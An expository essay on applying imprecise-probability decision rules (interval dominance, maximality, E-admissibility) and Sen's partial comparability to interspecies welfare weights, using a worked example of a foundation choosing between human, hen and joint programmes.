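# Decision rules for helping humans, animals and AI systems when their welfare weights are imprecise

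## The choice between humans, animals and AI systems

Interspecies welfare comparisons are judgements about how much a benefit to a member of one species matters against a benefit to a member of another. Anyone who could spend a limited budget on more than one kind of being has to make them, explicitly or implicitly. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, gives the example of a zoo manager who can spend renovation money on either new logs for a tank of ten lungfish or a heated rock for one lion. A foundation that pays for malaria nets instead of a campaign against battery cages has likewise, in effect, put a value on the welfare of hens relative to that of people.

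People disagree widely about how much animals matter relative to humans. *Valuing impacts across species* (2024), a research agenda from Rethink Priorities, cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who contrasts two views. Some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they matter comparably, or at least 1 to 10% as much, in which case farm animal welfare might come to dominate the alternatives.

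A decision-maker who cannot tell who is right about welfare weights still has to decide how to spend the money. Statisticians and philosophers have developed several rules for choosing when a probability is known only to lie within a range. With some care, the same rules apply when a being's welfare weight is known only to lie within a range.

### Welfare, moral patients and weights

Welfare is how well or badly things go for a being. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts a being as a welfare subject if things can be good or bad for it in themselves, not merely as a means to something else. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, the satisfaction of desires, or having goods such as knowledge and friendship.

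A moral patient is a being that others have moral reasons to treat in certain ways for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering one has some reason to avoid for the animal's sake, regardless of the consequences for others. On the utilitarian reading, anyone deciding what to do must count a moral patient's welfare.

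Whether any AI system is a moral patient remains an open question, which the research field of AI welfare studies. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises this field. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it is reasonable to give significant probability to the view that some AIs have wellbeing. The evidence is hard to weigh because, as *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) points out, sentience would probably be enough to make a system a moral patient but was relatively unlikely to be present in the systems of the time, while minimal agency was relatively likely to be present but relatively unlikely to be enough.

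A welfare weight is how much one unit of a being's welfare counts relative to one unit of human welfare. A hen's weight may differ from 1 because her best and worst experiences are less intense than a person's (a difference in capacity for welfare). It may also differ because the same amount of welfare matters less morally in a hen than in a person (a difference in moral status). Unitarians such as Peter Singer deny that moral status comes in degrees, so they think only capacity affects the weight. Hierarchists such as Shelly Kagan think status can affect it too.

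Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* contains a worked conversion that shows a weight in use. An individual's welfare range is the distance between the worst and best states it can reach. Suppose that a chicken's range is 10% of a human's, that the average hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as a hen can be, and that in a cage-free system she is a quarter as badly off. Leaving the cage then recovers 25% of the negative half of her range. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.1 gives 0.025, so each hen gains, per year, the equivalent of 0.025 of a year of healthy human life. In the vocabulary of weights, the hen gains 0.25 hen units, the welfare weight is 0.1, and the product is in human units. (The calculation also assumes that good and bad states extend equally far from neutral.)

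The total value of an option is the sum of such products, one for each group that the option affects. If option $a$ gives group $i$ a welfare gain of $g_i(a)$ and the group's weight is $w_i$, then

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i \, g_i(a).$$

Adding up welfare in this way is a moral commitment. The sum includes neither rights nor extra priority for the worst off, so anyone who cares about these will want to account for them separately.

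### Uncertain outcomes, uncertain weights and sets of weights

A campaign for hens may fail, or companies may break the pledges it wins from them. These are uncertainties about what an option will achieve, and the usual way to handle them is to multiply each possible gain by its probability and add the results. They concern the gains $g_i$ and would remain even if everybody agreed on the weights.

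A probability distribution can represent uncertainty about the weights. Rethink Priorities estimates a chicken's welfare range relative to a human's at 0.002 at the 5th percentile, 0.332 at the median and 0.869 at the 95th, after adjusting for the chance that chickens are not sentient. It calls these figures placeholders, though the best available. Someone who accepts such a distribution can still maximise expected total welfare, because with human welfare as the fixed unit, the calculation requires only the mean of the chicken's weight.

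A weight set contains every combination of weights that the decision-maker does not rule out, and it attaches no probability to any of them. This makes it different from a distribution that spreads probability evenly. *The acuity problem*, a forum post about how little is known of the intensity of animals' feelings, distinguishes having no idea whether something is true from having a credence of 0.5 in it. Similarly, an even distribution between 0.02 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.26, but the range alone has no mean.

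Someone may have a set of welfare weights instead of a single number because several weights fit everything anyone has observed. It may also be that no exact number exists.

Browning's example of two otters shows that measurements can fail to settle how two animals' welfare compares. Paddy and Sneezy are each given some crayfish, and their keeper combines vocalisation, heart rate and other signs into a score of 200 for Paddy and 100 for Sneezy. If both otters express a given feeling equally strongly, Paddy is enjoying the meal twice as much. But suppose Paddy's scores reach 350 under her favourite conditions and Sneezy's reach only 180. If the two have the same capacity for enjoyment, each is at around 0.6 of the maximum, and they like the crayfish about equally. The measurements fit both interpretations, even though the otters belong to the same species. Comparing a hen with a person leaves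 more room for disagreement because they have much less in common.

The philosopher Isaac Levi drew a related distinction for probabilities in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999). He calls a judgement imprecise when the agent is committed to one number but cannot identify it, and indeterminate when the agent recognises more than one number as permissible. Levi says indeterminacy can come from a cool judgement, rather than confusion, that a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). A person who believes there is a single weight but cannot identify it should make choices that all fit some single number, while a person who thinks the weight is indeterminate doesn't have to.

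### The running case

A foundation can fund one of three programmes that cost the same. In this invented example, the human programme yields 100 human units of welfare and the hen programme yields 1,000 hen units. The joint programme yields 45 human units and 450 hen units, which is 10% less than half of what each separate programme yields, to reflect the overhead of running two operations. Under the assumptions of the cage example above, 1,000 hen units would mean keeping 4,000 hens out of cages for a year.

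The foundation treats the yields as settled. Its difficulty is the hen weight, which it can place only between 0.02 and 0.5. That is a wide range, though narrower than the one between Rethink Priorities' 5th and 95th percentiles. (A measure for AI systems, whose weight might be zero, joins the case later.)

| Option | Yield | Total at hen weight 0.02 | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
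| Human programme | 100 human units | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hen programme | 1,000 hen units | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Joint programme | 45 human units and 450 hen units | 54 | 90 | 270 |

The human and hen programmes tie where 100 = 1,000*w*, so their crossover weight is a hen weight of 0.1. Below it the human programme has the highest total of the three, and above it the hen programme does. The range of weights the foundation accepts includes values on both sides of 0.1, so maximising total value does not select a single programme. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* makes a similar point about beliefs, that maximising expected value is not well defined for someone who holds a set of probability distributions.

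A wide range of welfare weights is not a problem if it lies entirely on one side of the crossover. If the foundation had been able to place the hen weight between 0.2 and 0.5, the hen programme would win at every point and the foundation would need no special rule. Real comparisons can be harder to settle. *The acuity problem* takes an example from Clatterbuck (2025). On that work's assumptions, an expected-value maximiser should prioritise farmed insects over chickens if chickens' welfare ranges are less than about 8.5 times as wide as insects', and chickens otherwise. According to the post, the evidence leaves deep uncertainty about whether the true ratio is above or below 8.5.

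Taking the middle of the range does not settle the choice, because the result depends on the unit of account, meaning the kind of being whose weight is fixed at 1. With humans as the unit, the middle hen weight is 0.26, so the hen programme is worth 260 human units and the human programme 100. If the foundation expresses the same opinions with hens as the unit, one unit of human welfare counts for between 2 and 50 units of hen welfare. The middle of that range is 26, so the human programme is worth 2,600 hen units and the hen programme 1,000.

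### Rules made for probabilities

The rules that might help come from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which is usually illustrated with a coin whose bias is uncertain. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) supposes that the chance of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. Among the options are a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a hedge that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 40%, the hedge if it is between 40% and about 67%, and the bet on heads if it is above that. Since both thresholds fall within the possible range, maximising expected value requires picking a probability first. Troffaes observes that this choice is arbitrary and that the answer changes with it.

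The foundation's choice has the same mathematical form. If heads has probability $p$, an option's expected value is $p$ times its payoff on heads plus $(1-p)$ times its payoff on tails, which is a straight line when plotted against $p$. An option's total value is also a straight line when plotted against the hen weight: flat for the human programme, rising by 10 human units for every 0.01 of weight for the hen programme, and by 4.5 for the joint one. Because expected value is linear in the probabilities and total value is linear in the weights, a rule that compares the heights of such lines over a permitted range can use weights in place of probabilities.

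Linearity also shortens the calculations. A straight line reaches its highest and lowest points at the ends of the range, and two different lines cross at most once. The foundation therefore need only check hen weights of 0.02 and 0.5 to learn whether one programme beats another at every weight in the range. With more kinds of beings, the lines become planes, and the foundation would check the corners of the weight set instead, provided the set has straight edges.

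The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* suggests picturing a set of probability functions as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. A set of welfare weights can be pictured the same way. Members who put the hen weight below 0.1 favour the human programme, and those who put it above 0.1 favour the hens. The committee can't decide by majority vote, because the set contains no information about how many members are on each side.

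Applying the rules to values has precedents. Levi defined his test for sets of permissible valuations, which may differ in their utilities as well as their probabilities. Each hen weight supplies one such valuation. In operations research, *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) treats options that score on several criteria, where the decision-maker adds up the weighted scores but knows only linear constraints on the weights. The foundation's problem has the same structure, with groups of beings in place of criteria.

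Welfare weights differ from probabilities in two important ways. Probabilities always sum to 1, which fixes their scale, whereas somebody has to choose which being's weight will be 1, and the failed attempt to use a midpoint showed that this choice can matter. The reasons for following a rule can also differ. Troffaes, following the statistician Peter Walley, explains some of the rules by the price a person would pay for a gamble before seeing the outcome. The outcome settles what the gamble pays, but no later event reveals what a hen's welfare was worth, even after the benefits to people and hens have arrived. The arithmetic therefore carries over from probabilities to weights, but a defence of a rule that relies on betting does not.

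Any rule that might replace plain maximising should narrow the choice, since a rule that permits all three programmes gives the foundation no guidance. But selecting a single option doesn't prove that a rule is good. Troffaes notes that some rules usually do this even when the decision-maker is completely ignorant. The verdict should therefore also not depend on anything arbitrary, such as whether a human or a hen is the unit of account, or an endpoint of 0.02 that could just as well have been 0.03.

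## Setting out the range of weights

People usually start with a rough opinion, such as that a hen's suffering matters much less than a person's but is far from trivial, rather than a range as definite as 0.02 to 0.5. They have to turn such opinions into a weight set before they can apply any decision rule. The economist Amartya Sen worked out a way to do this for comparisons between people.

### Partial comparability

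Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes. Some, like Alfred Marshall, treated different people's welfare as fully comparable, and others, like Lionel Robbins, treated it as not comparable at all. Many everyday judgements fit neither view. Sen (1999) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who according to legend played music while Rome burned. Most people accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if they couldn't say exactly how his pleasure compares with any one Roman's suffering.

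Sen's model multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds up the results, as a utilitarian would, but it takes the weights from a set instead of fixing them. If $W$ is the set of weights and $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s utility in outcome $x$, then $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ when

$$\sum_i w_i \, u_i(x) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i \, u_i(y) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W.$$

If $x$ is ahead at some weights and behind at others, the two outcomes remain unranked.

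The Nero case requires little precision about the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the fire gives Nero 10 units of utility and takes 1 unit from each of 100,000 other Romans, who all have the same weight. The fire then makes things worse overall as long as a unit of Nero's utility counts for less than 10,000 times as much as a unit of another Roman's, so anyone sure of that can condemn the fire.

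The Pareto ranking places one outcome above another only if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, so it cannot rank the burning of Rome as worse, because Nero gains. A complete utilitarian ranking can, but it requires an exact ratio between every two people's weights. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes Sen's ranking as incomplete but able to order more pairs of outcomes than the Pareto ranking. How many more depends on the size of the set $W$. If $W$ allows every combination of positive weights, Nero's weight can be arbitrarily large relative to everyone else's, and the ranking contains only the Pareto comparisons. If $W$ fixes every ratio, the ranking is complete. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, proves that shrinking a similar set, of admissible utility functions, can add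 comparisons but never overturns one that already held. A decision-maker who adds a new judgement about the weights therefore keeps every earlier conclusion.

Sen thinks that quite limited comparability is often enough for social decisions. Pivato's examples include moving wealth from the fabulously rich to the very poor and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. In these cases, only an extreme ratio of weights could reverse the verdict. The choice between people and hens is closer, since the crossover weight of 0.1 lies well inside the foundation's range of weights. Sen's view may therefore not hold for choices between species.

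People who reject simple addition because they want to give priority to the worst off can also use this approach. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) characterise incomplete rankings based on a set of concave functions, under which a unit of benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. Disagreement about how much more is a reason to keep several functions in the set, just as disagreement about hens is a reason to keep several weights.

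### Rays and cones

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes the totals but not their order. A human weight of 1 with a hen weight of 0.1 therefore represents the same opinion as a human weight of 10 with a hen weight of 1. On a graph of hen weight against human weight, all such pairs lie on a ray, a straight line starting at the origin. The foundation accepts every ray on which the hen weight is between 0.02 and 0.5 times the human weight. Together these rays form a wedge, or a cone when there are three or more groups.

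Choosing a unit of account means taking a slice through the cone, which is why the foundation's opinions could appear earlier both as hen weights from 0.02 to 0.5 and as human weights from 2 to 50. The same rays pass through both slices, so a programme that beats another at every point of the first slice also does so at every point of the second. However, some decision rules also compare totals at different points, and for those rules the choice of slice matters.

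*Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) shows how an upper and a lower bound on the ratio of two people's weights sort every possible change into improvements, losses and unranked changes. The foundation can do the same using the number of hen units gained for each human unit given up. More than 50 would be an improvement at every permitted weight, fewer than 2 would be a loss at every permitted weight, and anything in between is unranked. Switching from the human programme to the hen programme gains 10 hen units for each human unit given up, so it is unranked. The hen programme would have to yield more than 5,000 hen units, instead of 1,000, to beat the human programme at every permitted weight.

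### Which ratios to bound

With only people and hens, the foundation has one ratio to bound. Adding pigs and salmon makes six pairs, but the foundation doesn't need to judge each one separately. Baucells and Shapley (2000) show in *Multiperson Utility* that, under certain conditions, comparisons within $n-1$ pairs determine all the weights in a group of $n$ people, provided the pairs link everyone without forming a loop. For four kinds of beings, three comparisons would be enough, such as hens with people, hens with pigs and hens with salmon. The other three ratios follow by multiplication.

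Extra comparisons can reveal a contradiction. Suppose someone thinks that a human unit is worth 4 pig units and a pig unit is worth 2 hen units, but also that a human unit is worth 20 hen units. They could swap 20 hen units for 1 human unit, the human unit for 4 pig units, and the pig units for 8 hen units. Each swap looks fair to them, but they end up with 12 fewer hen units. Baucells and Shapley derive a "no arbitrage" condition that excludes such combinations.

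Ranges are easier to keep consistent with one another than exact weights. If a human unit is worth between 2 and 10 pig units, and a pig unit between 1 and 2 hen units, then a human unit is worth between 2 and 20 hen units. A direct judgement that a human unit is worth between 5 and 15 hen units would narrow that range. If the direct judgement were instead between 30 and 50, no weights would satisfy all three judgements, and at least one of them would have to change.

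It makes sense to start with the comparisons that seem most secure, and these need not involve humans. Rethink Priorities has a credence of 0.7 that the welfare ranges of the farmed vertebrates it studied are all within a factor of two of one another, and 0.65 that those of humans and these animals are within a factor of 10. Both figures assume that the animals are sentient and that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience (hedonism). Someone who shares these opinions could set quite tight bounds on the ratio between the weights for pigs and hens, and much looser bounds on the ratio between those for hens and people.

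### Where the bounds come from

One way to find the bounds is to look for clear cases, as Sen did. The foundation could ask how many hen units would definitely outweigh one human unit, and how many definitely would not. If it answers 50 and 2, its range for the hen weight is 0.02 to 0.5. This method is quick, but the answers may reflect the conclusion somebody hopes to reach. Rethink Priorities questions whether people should trust their intuitions about how much welfare animals can have, especially when thinking about the practical implications.

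Its own estimates start from theories about what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping an animal to learn or to weigh one need against another. The researchers chose traits that should vary with those functions and reviewed the evidence on more than 100 of them across 11 farmed species. They then built several models to turn the findings into welfare ranges, discarded some of the models, and used repeated random sampling to obtain a distribution from the rest. They adjusted the results for the probability that each species is sentient and for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than others. For chickens, this produced the interval mentioned earlier, 0.002 to 0.869.

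If the foundation used that interval as its weight set, the hen programme would be worth anything from 2 to 869 human units. The foundation would also be accepting two choices that the evidence did not dictate. The first is which percentiles to use, since the 10th and 90th would give a narrower set. The second is which models to include. For pigs, the 5th percentile is 0.005 when the estimate includes a model based on neuron counts, and 0.20 when it does not. Rethink Priorities itself doubts that neuron counts are a good guide to welfare ranges, and describes the weight it gives them as a kind of compromise with what others in its community believe. If leaving out that model raised the hen figure similarly, the whole range would be above the crossover weight, which would settle the foundation's choice.

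Disagreement among scholars is another possible source of bounds. In *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty*, Bruns and Davies (2022) ran a simulation that drew from the major viewpoints in animal ethics for six animals, including chickens. They weighted the theories by an informal estimate of how common each is in the literature. Their 90% intervals ran from no value to as much value as a human. A range that wide includes nearly every view but would settle few decisions. They also report narrower 40% intervals, but a foundation that adopted one would be ignoring 60% of the simulated results. With either interval, the popularity of a view is weak evidence for it.

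### The acuity problem

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to compare welfare between species, but thinks many people are too confident in its figures. The acuity problem, an argument from the same year, gives a specific reason for caution. Much of the evidence about animals' welfare ranges concerns the complexity of the choices they face and can handle. According to the argument, this is evidence of acuity, the number of levels of pleasure and pain an animal can tell apart, and an animal with greater acuity doesn't necessarily feel more intense pleasure or pain.

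Acuity and range can, in principle, vary separately. A man who could feel the slight discomfort of an overheated room and the worst agony a human can suffer, but nothing in between, would have low acuity and a wide range. A creature with a trillion grades of pain, none worse than a pinprick, would have high acuity and a narrow range.

Evolution might not link how finely an animal distinguishes pains to how intense its worst pain is. Imagine an ant with only two levels of pain. Mild hunger and the fear of drowning are both at level 1, and starvation is at level 2. When the ant is mildly hungry and sees a leaf floating on a puddle, it may well risk its life for the leaf, because the hunger and the fear feel equally bad. Natural selection could correct this by adding a level between 1 and 2 for dangers that are worse than mild hunger but not as bad as starving. It could also move starvation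 to a new level 3 and use level 2 for drowning. Either change would let the ant make finer distinctions and better choices, but only the second would make its worst pain worse. An observer could not tell from the ant's better choices which change had happened.

There are reasons to expect some link between how many levels of feeling an animal has and how extreme those levels get. Severe pain could harm a simple animal by distracting it from its other needs, or it could take a lot of biological resources to produce, so perhaps only animals that need many levels evolve extreme ones. But an animal close to death ought to ignore everything else, and nobody has established that intense feelings take more resources to produce than subtle ones. A defender of the link could answer that the capacity for agony burdens an animal all its life, not just in emergencies. Another reason is that evolution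 must have widened the range at least once, when feeling first appeared, and might have done so again. But there were no existing levels to subdivide then, so the first step tells us little about the later ones.

We don't know how often evolution added levels within the range and how often it extended the range, so assuming that it did each half the time would be too precise. Even if that assumption were right, the range might grow in proportion to acuity, much more slowly, or much faster, and each relationship implies different weights.

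The objection seems sound as a criticism of narrow ranges. It gives no reason to think that hens matter less than the existing estimates imply, since a hen with few levels of pain could still feel very intense pain. Both bounds should therefore move outwards, but it is hard to say how far, because the arguments for and against a link between the number of pain levels and their intensity are mostly speculation about evolution.

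### Whether to allow zero

Lowering the bound to zero allows that hens might not count at all, and is a much bigger step than lowering it from 0.02 to 0.002. With a lower bound of 0.02, the hen programme beats the human programme at every weight in the range if it yields more than 5,000 hen units. With 0.002 it needs more than 50,000, and with zero no yield is large enough.

The usual reason to include zero in the set of weights is doubt about sentience. But the foundation may already have accounted for that doubt by multiplying the hens' gains by the probability that hens are sentient, and in that case including zero for the same reason would count the doubt twice. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability that normal adult chickens are sentient below 0.3. The foundation assumes that hens are sentient and keeps its lower bound at 0.02. Zero is harder to exclude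 for AI systems.

### Weights that move together

Separate ranges for each kind of being leave out whatever the decision-maker believes about how the weights are related. Suppose the foundation also has to choose between a pig programme that yields 600 pig units and a hen programme that yields 500 hen units. It puts the pig weight and the hen weight each between 0.02 and 0.5. The pig programme is then worth between 12 and 300 human units, and the hen programme between 10 and 250. Each programme is better under some combination of weights within these ranges, so both remain permissible.

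Now suppose, for illustration, that the foundation judges that a pig unit counts for at least as much as a hen unit, though someone could reasonably reject this. The pig programme is then worth at least 600 hen units, while the hen programme is worth 500. The pig programme is better at every point that remains in the weight set, so the foundation can rule out the hen programme.

| Pig weight | Hen weight | Pig programme (human units) | Hen programme (human units) | Fits the judgement? |
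|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 300 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 250 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 12 | 250 | No |

On a graph of the two weights, the separate ranges form a square, and the judgement removes one corner, leaving a triangle. The pig and hen weights can each still be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5. Recording only the two ranges therefore wouldn't show that the judgement had been made, even though it settles a choice that the square leaves open.

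The judgement is stronger than it needs to be, because the pig programme is better as long as a pig unit counts for more than five-sixths of a hen unit. The opinion that no farmed vertebrate's welfare range is more than double another's would not be enough. It allows a pig unit to be worth half a hen unit, and the pig programme would then be worth 300 hen units, compared with 500 for the hen programme. The grounds for the judgement matter too. Someone who ranks pigs higher because they can solve harder problems is relying on the inference that the acuity problem challenges.

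Published intervals can mislead in the same way when people read them separately. Rethink Priorities gives pigs a range of 0.005 to 1.031. If any value in that range could be paired with any value in the range for chickens, a hen unit could count for more than 170 times as much as a pig unit, or a pig unit for more than 500 times as much as a hen unit, and few people believe either. Much of the uncertainty is common to both animals, because it concerns how any animal compares with a human. For example, rejecting hedonism might reduce the organisation's animal estimates by about two-thirds. If it reduced the weights for pigs and chickens by the same proportion, the ratio between them would stay the same.

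### Separate points from rival theories

A continuous range suits someone who thinks that any weight between the bounds might be right. Other people are torn between a few theories and see no reason to accept the weights in between. For example, the low end of the pig estimates comes from counting neurons, while the high end comes from a model on which animals with simpler minds feel more because they are less able to explain away feelings such as a pet's anxiety at the sight of a suitcase. A weight halfway between might fit neither theory. The weight set could then consist of separate points, or of several short ranges if each theory leaves some details open.

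Keeping the points separate preserves the connections between weights. Suppose one theory gives pigs a weight of 0.05 and hens 0.02, while another gives both 0.5. The pig programme is worth 30 human units and the hen programme 10 on the first theory, and 300 and 250 on the second, so the pig programme wins on both. If the foundation recorded only the ranges, 0.05 to 0.5 for pigs and 0.02 to 0.5 for hens, its weight set would include a pig weight of 0.05 with a hen weight of 0.5. At that combination, which neither theory supports, the hen programme would win by 250 to 30.

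When the range is a set of separate points, the hard decision is which theories to include. If three theories put the hen weight at 0.02, 0.3 and 0.5, the original choice between the human programme and the 1,000-unit hen programme depends on whether the foundation includes the first theory. Adding the weights between 0.02 and 0.3 would not change that comparison, because totals are linear in the weights. However, filling the gaps can add points at which a third programme is best, which matters for E-admissibility.

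## Ruling out options: interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

Once the foundation has a weight set, it can use interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility to rule out programmes. These rules differ in how easily they remove an option. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes interval dominance and maximality as ways to screen out dominated strategies without forcing a unique choice. E-admissibility does not force a unique choice either, so several programmes may remain whichever rule the foundation uses.

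### How the rules work

Write $W$ for the weight set and $V_w(a)$ for the total value of option $a$ at a point $w$ in that set. Interval dominance rules out an option if its highest total is below another option's lowest total. Option $a$ is therefore permissible when

$$\max_{w \in W} V_w(a) \;\ge\; \min_{w \in W} V_w(b) \quad \text{for every other option } b.$$

To apply interval dominance, the foundation works out the lowest and highest total of each option, finds the largest of the lowest totals, and discards every option whose highest total is below that figure. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021) point out in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance* that the option with the largest lowest total always survives, so the foundation doesn't need to calculate its highest total. Ten options therefore take only 19 calculations.

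Comparing ranges is flawed because the two totals can come from different weights. An option can survive because it would do well if hens mattered a lot and its rival would do badly if hens mattered very little, even though hens can't matter both a lot and very little. For this reason, Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, considers the resulting set of options too large.

Maximality compares options at the same weight. It rules out an option only if one other available option is better at every point of the weight set, so $a$ is permissible when

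$$\text{for every } b \text{ there is a } w \in W \text{ such that } V_w(a) \ge V_w(b).$$

Walley is the best-known advocate of maximality, though *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the idea to Robert Aumann's 1962 work. Sen favoured a similar rule for choosing from an incomplete ranking.

Here the foundation has to check every pair of options in both directions, which takes six checks for three options and 90 for ten. In each check, it subtracts one option's total from the other's and finds the smallest lead anywhere in the weight set. If that lead is positive, the option that is ahead eliminates the other. As before, the foundation only needs to look at the corners of the weight set. A single range has two corners, but separate ranges for ten kinds of animals would give 1,024. A computer would then find the smallest lead by linear programming, a standard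 method for finding the lowest or highest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

E-admissibility, which Levi proposed in 1974, permits an option only if it is best, or tied for best, at some single point of the weight set:

$$\text{there is a } w \in W \text{ such that } V_w(a) \ge V_w(b) \text{ for every } b.$$

The two conditions differ only in the order of their phrases. Under maximality, an option may match one rival at a low hen weight and another at a high one, whereas E-admissibility requires a single weight at which it matches all its rivals.

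Checking the corners is not enough for E-admissibility, because an option can be best only somewhere in the middle. Denœux gives a linear program that searches the whole set. Adapted to welfare weights, it is

$$\min_{w,\,\lambda} \; \sum_{b \ne a} \lambda_b \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_w(a) + \lambda_b \ge V_w(b), \quad \lambda_b \ge 0, \quad w \in W.$$

Each $\lambda_b$ is the number of units that would have to be added to option $a$ for it to match option $b$. The program finds the weights that minimize the sum of these numbers. If that sum is zero, $a$ is at least as good as every other option at those weights, so it is E-admissible. If the sum is positive, $a$ is never best. The foundation would solve one such program for each option.

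### Six bets on a coin

The coin example from Troffaes, in which the chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%, has six options: the bet on heads, the bet on tails, the hedge, a fixed payment, a second tails bet that pays a little on heads, and a second heads bet that loses a little on tails.

| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value at 28% | Expected value at 70% | Permitted by |
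|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | All three rules |
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | All three rules |
| Hedge | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | All three rules |
| Fixed payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance and maximality |
| Second heads bet | 4.10 | −0.30 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |
| Second tails bet | 0.50 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | None |

The fixed payment is worth 2.35 however the coin lands, and the second tails bet is never worth more than 2.30, so interval dominance removes that bet. It keeps the other five options because each could be worth at least 2.35.

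Maximality also removes the second heads bet, because the ordinary heads bet is worth more at every chance of heads in the range, by 0.19 at one end and 0.02 at the other. The second heads bet would be worth more only if the chance of heads were above 75%. Interval dominance does not remove it because the two bets' ranges of expected value overlap almost completely.

Maximality keeps the fixed payment because no single option is worth more at every probability. The fixed payment is worth more than the hedge if the chance of heads is below 35%, and more than the tails bet if that chance is above about 41%. No probability meets both conditions, so the fixed payment is never best and E-admissibility rules it out, leaving three options.

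Maximality always permits every option that E-admissibility permits, because an option that is best at some point cannot be worse than a rival at every point. Maximality also rules out every option that interval dominance rules out, because an option whose highest total is below a rival's lowest is worse than that rival at every point. Someone with a long list of options can therefore start with interval dominance, which is quick, and apply the stricter rules only to the options that remain.

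Troffaes also points out that under each of these rules, narrowing the set of probabilities never adds a permissible option, so better evidence about hens can rule out a programme but can't reinstate one.

### The foundation's three programmes

In the running case, the human programme has the highest minimum total, at 100 human units. The other two could each be worth more than that, so interval dominance rules out none of the three.

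Maximality removes nothing either, because no programme beats another at every hen weight. At a weight of 0.02, the human programme scores 100 units, the joint programme 54 and the hen programme 20. At 0.5 the order reverses, with the hen programme at 500, the joint programme at 270 and the human programme at 100.

E-admissibility removes the joint programme because no hen weight makes it at least as good as both alternatives. It matches the human programme only if the hen weight is at least 0.122, and it matches the hen programme only if the weight is at most 0.082. The linear program gives the same answer. The smallest possible sum of top-ups is about 18 units, at a hen weight of about 0.082, where the joint programme ties with the hen programme but is still 18 units behind the human one. This result follows from the 10% overhead, which makes the joint programme always worth 90% of the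 average of the other two, and therefore less than the better of them.

Now suppose the foundation gets new evidence and raises its lowest hen weight from 0.02 to 0.12, which is above the crossover weight of 0.1.

| Option | Total, hen weight 0.02 to 0.5 | Permitted by | Total, hen weight 0.12 to 0.5 | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programme | 100 | All three rules | 100 | None |
| Hen programme | 20 to 500 | All three rules | 120 to 500 | All three rules |
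| Joint programme | 54 to 270 | Interval dominance and maximality | 99 to 270 | Interval dominance |

The hen programme is now better than the joint programme at every weight, by 120 to 99 at the bottom of the range and 500 to 270 at the top, so maximality rules out the joint programme. Interval dominance keeps it, because its highest value, 270, is more than the hen programme's lowest, 120. But the joint programme is worth 270 only if the hen weight is 0.5, and at that weight the hen programme is worth 500.

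Interval dominance also gives a different answer if the foundation counts in hen units. The hen programme is then worth exactly 1,000 and the joint programme between 540 and 825, so interval dominance rules out the joint programme, even though only the unit of account has changed. Maximality and E-admissibility don't have this problem, because they compare totals only at the same weight.

Interval dominance is therefore a poor rule for making the final choice. It is still safe as a first screen, because any option it removes under any choice of unit is worse than some other option at every weight.

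### Narrow survivals

Maximality and E-admissibility can both permit options that hardly anyone would want to choose. If the lowest hen weight were exactly 0.1, the human programme would tie with the hen programme at that weight and lose at every other, but both rules, as defined here, would still permit the human programme. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, gives a similar case with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all do. The two are worth the same only if the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails. Bradley would first discard any option that is sometimes worse than some rival and never better, which removes the bet on ten heads.

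That repair is fragile, as he acknowledges. The bet on ten heads becomes permissible again if it also pays a tiny sum however the coin lands. Likewise, if the foundation's lowest hen weight were 0.099, the human programme would beat the hen programme by 1 unit at the bottom of the range and lose by 400 at the top, and both rules would permit the human programme.

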